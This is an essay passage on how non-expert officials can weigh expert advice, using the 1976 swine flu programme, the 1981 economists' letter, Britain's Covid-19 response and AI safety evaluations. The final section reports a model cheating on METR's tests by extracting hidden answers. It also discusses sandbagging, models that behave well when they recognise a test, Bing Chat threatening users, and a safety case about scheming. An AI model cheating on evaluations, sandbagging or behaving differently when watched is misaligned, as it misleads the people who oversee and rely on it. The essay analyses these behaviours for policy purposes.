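In both experiments, however, the debaters could quote a text that the judge lacked. A quotation is the kind of evidence Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, since the judge can rely on it without trusting the person who produces it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), added questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters' only advantage was their greater ability. Debate still beat a consultant who was assigned an answer at random. But compared with letting the judge, a weaker model, answer alone, debate clearly helped on the questions with a hidden text and had mixed results on the others.

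If Shah has left a bad year out of a table, Reed can show the minister the missing row. But if they disagree about a statistical method, each will give her an argument she can't check, and her position is closer to that of the judges in the mathematics questions.

The consultant in these comparisons was also unusually bad, because he argued for the wrong answer half the time, so his choice of side gave the judge no information. A minister who knows that her department's economist is right nine times in ten would do better to follow him than to rely on a procedure that is right 84 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues partly addressed this by letting the advisers choose which answer to defend. Judges then accepted wrong answers less often when an opponent was there to challenge them. This suggests using an opponent to check a good adviser rather than to replace one.

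The story questions had another advantage over politics, since hardly anyone has a strong prior opinion about a character in a story. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked both people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and sceptics to judge claims about the disease. Overall, people judged the claims about 10 per cent more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing one. Even the sceptics, who started from a mistaken view, became more accurate, but they gained only about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs.

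Judges also cannot safely use the debaters' confidence as a guide. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen asked AI models during debates how likely they were to win. The average estimate rose from about 73 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by the last round, although only one side in each debate could win.

### What a staged dispute leaves out

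If the minister gives Reed and Shah half an hour each, she will hear one economist on each side. She won't be able to tell from the meeting that Shah's view is much rarer than Reed's in the Treasury's comparison of forecasts. A fair chairman will make this even harder to see by giving both speakers equal time and respect. The same would happen in Pamuk's court, where the staff must find scientists to oppose every petition, including one that nearly every scientist supports.

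An official who knows how many experts hold each view may still be misled by hearing one from each side. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many members of a panel of economists had agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. This group was worse at distinguishing statements on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided. The comments apparently made the disagreement seem larger than the counts showed.

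A debate can also leave out somebody who ought to be there. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, argues that how a contest between experts is organised matters more than whether laypeople can pick out the true expert. He recalls that when experts from Britain's agriculture ministry considered how fallout from Chernobyl would affect sheep, they failed to recognise what Cumbrian farmers knew. A hearing between two of the ministry's scientists would probably have missed it too. The minister has a similar problem if both her economists ignore energy prices, since neither will gain an advantage by raising them. She could ask each what would make both forecasts wrong, and put the same question to an economist who has published neither.

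## Is expert agreement a sufficient reason to defer?

Suppose the economist who has published neither forecast agrees with Reed, as does everyone else the minister asks. Cheng's jury would treat that agreement as sufficient, and the minister may want to as well, since few people would blame her for following every expert she consulted.

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists whether the United States should vaccinate its whole population against swine flu, and all of them said yes. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government ignored 364 economists who condemned its budget, and people still argue about who was right. In early 2020 British ministers said they were following the science on Covid-19, and a public inquiry has since found that they acted too late.

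### Thirteen cases at Fort Dix

In January 1976 flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but laboratories identified thirteen cases, one of them fatal, of a virus that normally infects pigs. *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 report for Califano, explains why this worried the specialists. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it could evidently spread from person to person. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Scientists also believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about half a million Americans.

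Many specialists expected a pandemic soon anyway. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected, wrote in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the next was due by 1979. A lawyer could have pointed out that he was inferring this cycle from only two intervals.

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met to advise the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). By then investigators had searched worldwide for swine flu and had found no other cases except those they could trace to pigs. The committee agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not compare figures. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

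They did not settle whether to give the vaccine if no more cases appeared. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's public health school, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into anyone, let alone 200 million people. But he was a mild man and raised the matter gently. Nobody answered his question, and David Sencer, the CDC director, who was chairing the meeting, did not pursue it.

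### Two decisions, one deadline

Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished making the next winter's supply. Donald Millar, who managed the programme at the CDC, and his co-author Sencer recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the industry usually slaughtered its roosters at this point and then could not resume production for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to decide whether to order a swine flu vaccine.

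The government had much longer to decide whether to vaccinate everyone than to decide whether to order the vaccine. Sencer's own timetable had vaccination in full operation by the start of September. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March, prepared the clinics over the summer, and then decided whether to open them.

Sencer instead wrote a memo that combined the two decisions and described the choice as "go or no go". He asked for $134 million, $100 million of it for vaccine, to immunise 213 million people in three months. He offered four options, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought he had framed three of them to be rejected.

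There was a case for not waiting, because an injection takes about two weeks to give protection and air travellers could spread the virus quickly. CDC staff later used earlier pandemics to estimate how much time officials would have. In 1957 and 1968, outbreaks reached a third of the states 10 and 12 weeks, respectively, after laboratories first identified the viruses. To get ahead of a similar pandemic, officials would have to finish vaccinating within 8 to 10 weeks of the first sign of spread, but the staff thought this would take at least 9 to 11 weeks.

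On these figures, a stored vaccine would probably have come slightly too late. But the staff had evidence from only two pandemics, and they wrote this paper in May, after the president had committed himself. The estimated shortfall was only a week or two, so it would have been worth asking whether better preparation could get the vaccine out in time.

James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, considered ordering the vaccine first and deciding later how to distribute it. Somebody at the health department told him the disease would spread too fast for that, and he did not argue. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice.

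### A possibility with no odds

On 15 March Sencer put his case to David Mathews, the secretary of health. Mathews asked how probable an epidemic was, and an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean that the probability was above zero, which was enough for him. He thought no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that he had judged a risk of 2 or 5 per cent too small to spend money on.

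That morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that there was evidence a major epidemic would come in the autumn, and that it was projected to kill one million Americans. Five days earlier, most of the committee had privately thought an epidemic unlikely.

The missing odds mattered a great deal. Sencer's memo put the cost of the 1968–69 pandemic at $3.2 billion, and a budget official who knew the chance of another pandemic like it could have multiplied the two to get an expected cost.

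| Chance of a pandemic like that of 1968–69 | Expected loss without vaccination |
|---|---|
| 2% | $64 million |
| 4.2% | $134 million |
| 20% | $640 million |

If vaccination could prevent the whole loss, a programme costing $134 million was a poor bargain at 2 per cent, the bottom of the experts' private range, and an excellent one at 20 per cent, the top. This calculation is crude because it leaves out side effects and puts no separate value on lives, and a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would justify the programme even if it were much less likely. But it shows why an official needed to know which figure the experts meant.

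Officials had no estimate of the probability of an epidemic to dispute. The budget examiners suspected that the CDC was exaggerating, but they could hardly deny that an epidemic was possible, so they questioned the cost estimates instead. This failed because a few million dollars seemed trivial compared with a million possible deaths.

New evidence also could not weaken the claim that a pandemic was "possible". Suppose an adviser had put the chance at 20 per cent in March, or odds of 1 to 4, and had said that a spring without new cases was three times as likely if no pandemic was coming. After such a spring, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 12, or about 8 per cent. But a pandemic was still possible in July, so Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, could continue to describe it that way, as he did, and Ford had no grounds to reconsider.

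### The show of hands

Ford seems to have wanted to hear any objections. Before deciding, he asked to meet the best scientists, and aides recalled that he wanted a full range of views. Cavanaugh drew up the list with Cooper, who consulted Sencer. They invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines, partly because Salk seemed most likely to find a fault in the plan. The list left out Alexander, whom Cavanaugh had never met and nobody else suggested.

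At the meeting on 24 March, Ford called for a show of hands and then asked for objections, but nobody spoke. He offered to see anyone with doubts alone in the Oval Office, and waited there for a few minutes. Many of those present thought he had already made up his mind and was using them for show. One later regretted not telling him that immunisation should wait until the threat was real.

The raised hands were poor evidence that an epidemic was likely. The experts were all relying on the same outbreak and the same few pandemics, so a tenth expert's agreement added little to the first's, just as forecasters who copy one another should be counted only once. Some also had other reasons for saying yes. Salk saw a chance to close what he called the "immunity gap", and Reuel Stallones, a member of the CDC's committee, wanted to show what epidemiology could do for people. These motives were honourable,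 but they would have led both men to favour a big vaccination programme whether the risk was 2 per cent or 20.

Nobody in the room dissented, but that evening CBS News reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the programme premature and were afraid to say so publicly. Its sources included experts inside the CDC.

Trials then showed that one dose did not protect children. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, which required Congress to pass a law. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no link with the vaccine. In December the government stopped vaccinating because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis.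 The CDC's committee later estimated one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 injections, which would mean 200 to 400 cases among 40 million people. By February 1977 Sencer had lost his job.

### What the officials could have asked

In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg propose remedies a lay official could apply. They would have separated the order for vaccine from the decision to use it, and made Sencer list his assumptions. These included one dose per person, wide public acceptance and no need for a new law on liability. Most of the assumptions had nothing to do with virology, and several soon proved false.

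Neustadt and Fineberg would then have asked the experts for odds. Doctors disliked this. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give any, because they thought numbers without laboratory evidence were unscientific and would mislead the public. The worry is reasonable, since a minister may treat a guess of 10 per cent as a measurement. But Neustadt and Fineberg wanted the numbers mainly to start an argument. Two specialists who both say "possible" appear to agree, but if one says 2 per cent and the other says 20, somebody can ask why, and they will have to explain their reasoning to each other.

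When experts refuse to give odds, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking Alexander's question about what evidence would make them change course, and to what. An answer such as "we will start vaccinating after a second outbreak of a given size" would have given Ford something to check in July. It would also have let him stop without seeming to admit a mistake.

They drew up a longer set of questions for the next threat. The table paraphrases a few of them and adds what the answers might have revealed in 1976.

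| Question for the experts | What an answer might have revealed |
|---|---|
| How likely are no outbreak, scattered outbreaks and an epidemic, and within what time? | Most of the committee thought an epidemic unlikely |
| When must each decision be made, and which deadlines can move? | Only the order for vaccine was urgent |
| Which age groups need which doses? | Nobody yet knew what dose children needed |
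| What side effects do you expect, and how often? | A CDC scientist expected some nerve damage but could not say how much |
| What new information would change your advice, and in what way? | The committee had not decided |

An official can ask any of these questions without medical training. She may need help with the answers, so Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted competent scientists from outside the small field of flu research to check the logic. They could have asked how much anyone could infer from three pandemics, and they had no flu programme to protect. They might have missed something only a virologist would notice, but virologists were already well represented.

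Neustadt and Fineberg thought Ford was certain to approve some programme in any case, because the 1918 pandemic was on everyone's mind, but they expected that more attention to what was practicable would have changed its scale. They wrote after the epidemic had failed to appear, which made caution look wiser than it may have in March.

### Sencer's defence

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little. They note that the programme doubled the number of high-risk people who received a flu vaccine. If swine flu had spread that winter, they write, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. They add that the 1918 flu appeared at an army camp in April but did not spread widely until late summer, so a quiet spring was less reassuring than it seemed.

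The absence of an epidemic does not show that Ford decided badly, since a 10 per cent risk usually does not materialise. If an epidemic had arrived in November, people would have praised him for acting early, and might have blamed Alexander for suggesting delay.

But some criticisms would hold even if the epidemic had come. Officials would still have treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision, and the president would still have acted without knowing that his experts thought an epidemic unlikely. The principle of erring towards too much is a strong reason to make the vaccine but a weaker reason to inject it before a second outbreak, because injecting 200 million people also puts some lives at risk.

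Sencer and Millar are less convincing about how the fear of 1918 reached the White House. They write that the CDC had deliberately underemphasised it, and they blame a member of Mathews's staff for raising it. But the second "fact" in Sencer's own memo is that the virus was related to the one thought to have caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which he added had killed 450,000 people. They do accept that the decision to begin immunisation deserves serious debate, and that the programme was harder to stop because it had been made the president's own.

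### 364 signatures

In March 1981 Geoffrey Howe, Thatcher's chancellor, raised taxes by £4 billion, about 2 per cent of national income, during a recession. Most academic economists thought he should have supported demand, the total spending by people, firms and the government. Neild recalls in *The 1981 statement by 364 economists* that he and his Cambridge colleague Frank Hahn had meant to send The Times a letter signed by the two of them. They circulated a text to other universities instead.

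In the *Statement on Economic Policy* (1981), 364 economists declared that neither theory nor evidence supported the British government's belief that cutting demand would control inflation permanently and so bring about an automatic recovery. They warned that its policies would deepen the depression, erode British industry and threaten social and political stability. The Press (1981), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that they also said there were alternatives and that the government should urgently consider which was best. The signatories came from 36 universities, and five were former chief economic advisers to the government.

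The government expected the tax rise to help the economy indirectly. *How 364 economists got it totally wrong*, an article for the 25th anniversary, explains that the government expected higher taxes to reduce its borrowing and allow interest rates to fall. It also expected them to reassure investors, who remembered that governments in the 1970s had printed money to cover their deficits. This was Churchill's 1929 argument in reverse, with less state borrowing making room for private spending. An outsider could have asked about the size of the effect, as Keynes asked Hawtrey. Would lower interest rates produce an extra £4 billion of private spending, and how soon?

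Some economists, including Thatcher's adviser Alan Walters, agreed with ministers, so her government was choosing a minority of experts over a majority, not its own common sense over economics. That can be reasonable if the minority has better evidence, but much of the public reply was about the signatories themselves. The economist Ralph Harris wrote in *Beating inflation key to recovery* (1981) that the prominent names read like a list of people responsible for Britain's economic decline. It is fair to check experts' past performance, but whether those economists had caused the decline was disputed. The Spectator (1981) objected that there could not be "no basis" in theory for a belief that some recognised economists held. That does not follow, because a recognised economist can be wrong about theory, but it does show that the 364 had claimed more than most of them could have proved.

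The number of signatures is hard to interpret. All 364 economists had endorsed a text that two people sent round, so the signatures did not represent 364 separate analyses. Harris complained that nobody had invited him to sign, and ministers could not work out what share of the profession agreed with the text without knowing how many economists had seen it and refused. Still, an economist who thought the statement foolish could have declined to sign, so ministers could conclude from the list that opposition was widespread.

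### Who was right about 1981

The Institute of Economic Affairs' case against the 364 economists, given on the page for its book about the episode, is that from 1981 the economy grew continuously, inflation fell and, "eventually", employment rose. Most contributors to the book concluded that the economists had been wrong, according to *Truss' reverse-Thatcher moment*, an opinion piece from the New Zealand think tank NZ Initiative. The essay *Did the 1981 Budget refute naïve Keynesianism?* calls their predictions "quite wrong".

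If the signatories meant that output would go on falling, they were wrong. But unemployment kept rising for several years, so a jobless worker might well have thought that the depression was getting deeper. The recovery also does not show that the tax rise helped, because economists use the same theories that divided them in 1981 to estimate how Britain would have done without it. *It was bold, it was brutal, but who was proved right in 1981?*, a newspaper article from the 25th anniversary, describes Howe as unrepentant and some of his critics as at least partly unrepentant.

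The dispute has lasted partly because the signatories did not say by when the depression would deepen, or by how much. They also agreed that there were alternatives without saying which one they preferred. Howe could have asked them to forecast output and unemployment with and without his tax rise, and offered his own forecast. Neither forecast would have settled the theoretical dispute, but by 1983 each side would have had to explain any gap between its forecast and the results.

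### Britain in early 2020

During the Covid-19 pandemic, most scientific advice reached British ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government made it less effective by failing to state clear objectives. Scientists will recommend different measures depending on whether the aim is to keep hospitals from overflowing or to keep deaths as low as possible. Ministers were responsible for choosing the aim, even when they said they were following the science.

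At first the government aimed to slow the spread of the virus. By 13 March it was clear that cases were several times higher than previously estimated, and that this approach might overwhelm the health service. The government advised people to reduce contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry accepts that all four governments in the United Kingdom had clear and compelling advice to lock down by then, and that they were right to take it. But it concludes that they should have locked down a week earlier, and cites modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown, so it is much less certain than the finding that the delay led to more deaths.

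Heather Hallett, who chaired the Inquiry, was more critical of the weeks before. Her *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* calls February 2020 "a lost month", although the governments knew that in the worst case the virus might infect 80 per cent of the population. The health department gave misleading assurances, and many people across government believed that Britain was well prepared. A generalist could have tested that belief by asking how many people the country could test each day and how many patients its hospitals could take in the worst case.

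Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that many people in government had not understood what exponential growth would mean. If infections double every three days, 1,000 become about 5,000 in a week and about a million in a month. Officials need specialists to estimate the doubling time, but they can do the rest of the calculation themselves. A minister who had done so would have seen that waiting a week for better data could let the epidemic grow fivefold.

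Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, blames the scientists more. After the Inquiry reported, the BBC quoted him as saying that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing" because the country would reach natural herd immunity by September. The Inquiry's finding about clear advice concerns the decision of 23 March, so it does not by itself refute his account of the weeks before. If he is right, ministers had even more reason to ask the experts what evidence would change their minds. An answer in February, such as a certain number of patients in intensive care, might have sped up the change of course in March.

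### The missing economic advice

Ministers also had to weigh how restrictions would affect jobs and businesses, but they had much less to examine on that question. SAGE published its minutes and the evidence behind its advice, whereas the Treasury shared almost none of its analysis, even with economists it trusted. Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy makers approach the economic response to Covid 19* describes the Treasury's work as considerably more opaque than SAGE's, and questions the Treasury's decision not to use models that combined the epidemic with the economy.

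Without such a model, officials can easily misjudge what a lockdown costs. Suppose spending falls by 20 per cent during a lockdown. If frightened people would have stayed at home anyway and cut their spending by 12 per cent, the lockdown accounts for only 8 percentage points of the fall. To work this out, somebody has to combine epidemiologists' estimates of how many people would fall ill without restrictions with economists' estimates of how shoppers respond to illness.

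Robert Harrison, an official who had worked in national security, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he was surprised to find no domestic equivalent of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers a single assessment of the evidence on foreign threats. SAGE did something like this for science, but no permanent body combined science with other evidence. The Inquiry has recommended that other technical advice follow the same principles of transparency as scientific advice, according to a summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

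A single assessment would have spared ministers from comparing a long scientific paper with a private word from the Treasury. But it could also have hidden disagreements they needed to know about, as happened when Sencer told Washington that the committee was united. A combined assessment would need to state where its authors disagreed and by how much.

### What the experts had agreed on

Ford's scientists agreed that a pandemic was possible, and that was a sufficient reason to order the vaccine. The order was urgent and fairly cheap, and stored vaccine would hurt nobody. The same agreement could not justify mass vaccination, because the experts had never agreed on how likely a pandemic was or on what to do if no more cases appeared. They would have met most of Anderson's criteria for trustworthy experts, so checking their honesty and qualifications would not have revealed this gap, and somebody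 had to ask them what they had agreed on.

The belief in 2020 that Britain was well prepared was weaker still. Many people in government held it, but few of them had tested it, and a claim repeated for long enough can come to look like a consensus. In 1981 many economists dissented, and ministers could not easily tell what they were predicting. Asking the economists for dates and figures would have helped ministers judge the dissent, and would have been fairer than attacking the economists' records.

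The way events turned out is not enough to show that officials should listen to the lone doubter, as in 1976, or that a brave minister should defy the experts, as in 1981. Alexander's question deserved an answer whether or not the epidemic came. In 2022 Liz Truss, another prime minister who defied orthodox economic opinion, announced large tax cuts without showing how she would pay for them. Investors were alarmed, and her government withdrew nearly all of the cuts within weeks.

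The nurses' minister can therefore give great weight to economists who side with Reed, but she should also ask them whether they made their own forecasts or read his, which figure, if it came out next month, would change their minds, and how likely they think it is that inflation will pass 3 per cent. If one puts that probability at 5 per cent and another at 30, they agree about Reed's forecast but disagree about the risk she is taking with the pay offer.

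## What a generalist can and cannot judge in AI safety evidence

The nurses' minister could compare dozens of inflation forecasts, many from forecasters with long track records. Suppose she moves to the technology department, where she must decide whether government offices may let a new AI model write and run software on their computers. The developer tells her the model is safe enough for this work, but some researchers say nobody can know that yet.

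Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why AI developers know less about what they have built than aircraft makers do. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, so they can work out how each part might fail. Developers train an AI model on huge amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do. A supplier may also update the model later without telling the customer, who then relies on tests of an older version.

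### What officials receive

Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and usually produce a score or a success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, mentions a competition in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

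A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached its High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines these levels itself, so an official has to look up what "High" means before judging how concerned to be.

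A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that its model cannot break into a department's payroll system, and cite as evidence that the model failed in fifty attempts on a copy. The developer also has to explain why those failures support the claim, for instance because the copy has the same defences as the original and the testers gave the model tools as good as a criminal's. If the developer reports only a test score, readers have to supply that explanation themselves.

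An incident report, which describes something that went wrong with a system, can reveal a failure that no tester thought of, but only if somebody writes it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the causes. Several jurisdictions have since developed incident reporting, though too recently for anyone to know how useful it will be. An official who has heard of few incidents should not assume that few have happened.

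### One model, three time horizons

The minister's staff might tell her that a model has a "time horizon" of 11 hours, which means that it completes tasks of that length about half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time a person would need to do it, not the time the model runs. To estimate the time horizon, evaluators give the model tasks of many lengths and find the length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

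In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's three models. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to count the runs with cheating. An invented example of forty runs shows why this matters.

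| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Runs with cheating | Honest failures | Success rate, cheating as failure | Success rate, cheating left out | Success rate, cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50 per cent at a task length between 4 and 16 hours. If the evaluators leave those runs out, it falls to 50 per cent between 16 and 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50 per cent, so the time horizon is longer than any task in the test. METR's real results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary in the same way.

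| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from the rival developer Anthropic. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

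A run with cheating does not show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes that it could not, which tends to make the figure too low, and counting it as a success assumes that it could, which tends to make the figure too high. Leaving these runs out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so exclusion is not a neutral compromise.

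The minister may care more about the cheating than the time horizon, because a model that can extract a hidden answer from a test has a skill she would not want it to use on the payroll system.

### Questions she could ask without training

A briefing that gave only the figure of 11.3 hours would leave out all this. She could find it out by asking plain questions like those Neustadt and Fineberg drew up for vaccine experts. If she asked what the evaluators had counted as success, they would have to tell her about the cheating. If she asked how the figure would change if they counted differently, she would learn of the alternative figures of 71 and 270 hours. She could also ask how far wrong the figure might be, and learn that even the standard method gave a range of 5 to 40 hours.

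The minister's most useful question might be whether the evaluators' conclusion depends on the number. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. She would then know to ask about those scores and who had checked them.

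These questions work only if the evaluators have looked for cheating. A developer that ran the same tests but never examined how its model got the answers could report a misleadingly long time horizon in good faith. The official can ask how the evaluators searched, but she will need help to judge whether they searched well enough.

### Questions that need a specialist

The minister will also need help to decide whether the tasks in a test represent the risk she is worried about. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The minister can ask what harm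 a test is supposed to represent, but someone must understand both the model and the government's network to judge whether success at software puzzles predicts damage to that network.

A second difficulty is judging whether the evaluators tested the model's full ability. A failure shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning and a setup guide. A generalist could ask whether the evaluators had switched off the safeguards, but she could not tell whether better tools would have doubled the score. In experiments, some models have also done worse in evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging.

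The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose the minister thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe for her purpose. Suppose also that a safe model passes a test of conduct 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent. A pass makes the odds 3 to 1 that the model is safe. But if an unsafe model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well as a result, it too might pass 90 per cent of the time, and a pass would leave the odds even. She can follow this arithmetic, but only a specialist can say which case applies, and even a specialist may not be sure. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

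METR found the model's obvious misconduct partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that a fall in incidents could be good or bad news. METR thinks nobody can tell which it is by testing a model before release, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

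### Whom the minister could believe

If the minister cannot judge the evidence herself, she can use Goldman's five signs of a trustworthy expert, which include how experts argue and how often they have been right.

Agreement among experts helps her on some points. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* agree, for instance, that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. She will find less agreement on the gravest risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked on the report, have written elsewhere that estimates of the probability of disaster from future human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. If an official asks them for odds, they may refuse, as Sencer did in 1976.

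She should also be careful when counting opinions. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani both helped write the report, although Casper had criticised Bommasani's views on regulation. If she counts the report and their separate papers as three independent sources, she will count both of them twice.

Commercial interests are easy to find. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Casper and colleagues point out that companies also produce much of the research, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among the 20 organisations that had the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Other interests favour playing up risk. A company that describes its model as dangerously capable may be advertising it, and a researcher who studies disasters may hope that a worried minister will fund more research.

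The evaluators depend on the developers too. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This openness is a reason to trust METR, but the minister cannot know whether some other company has blocked a worse result, just as the regulator could not tell a factory with a bad result from one that nobody had tested.

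A generalist can learn little from credentials, because the science of measuring AI capabilities is still immature. A doctorate in machine learning does not show that its holder can design a good test of risk. Track records are short and may not carry over to new models. Evaluators who measured earlier models accurately could still misjudge one that cheats more.

A record without disasters is particularly weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 39 per cent.

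Goldman's remaining sign is how well experts answer their critics. The minister will rarely see a developer do this in detail, because few outsiders have yet examined a developer's whole argument in public.

### Six reviewers and a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer did not intend. It concerned the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the argument had two premises:

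- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by its poor results on tests of both.

If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. A generalist can see that the conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the premises.

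*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how a team of six examined the safety case, each working about a day a week for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and wrote down their doubts. Then they went through it claim by claim, worked out ways the model could do harm, and weighed the evidence for each premise. Finally, they wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

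Some of what the reviewers found required no knowledge of AI. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether this meant its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research.

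They also attacked the first premise with two examples from the news in which nobody had hidden anything. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

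The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence against the assumption as DeepMind stated it. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a deliberate saboteur could do as much damage without stealth. A minister could have thought of both examples and noticed their limits.

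The second premise required more expertise. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. The tests mostly examined the model alone, whereas in real use it might have tools and stored information that would make concealment easier. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging.

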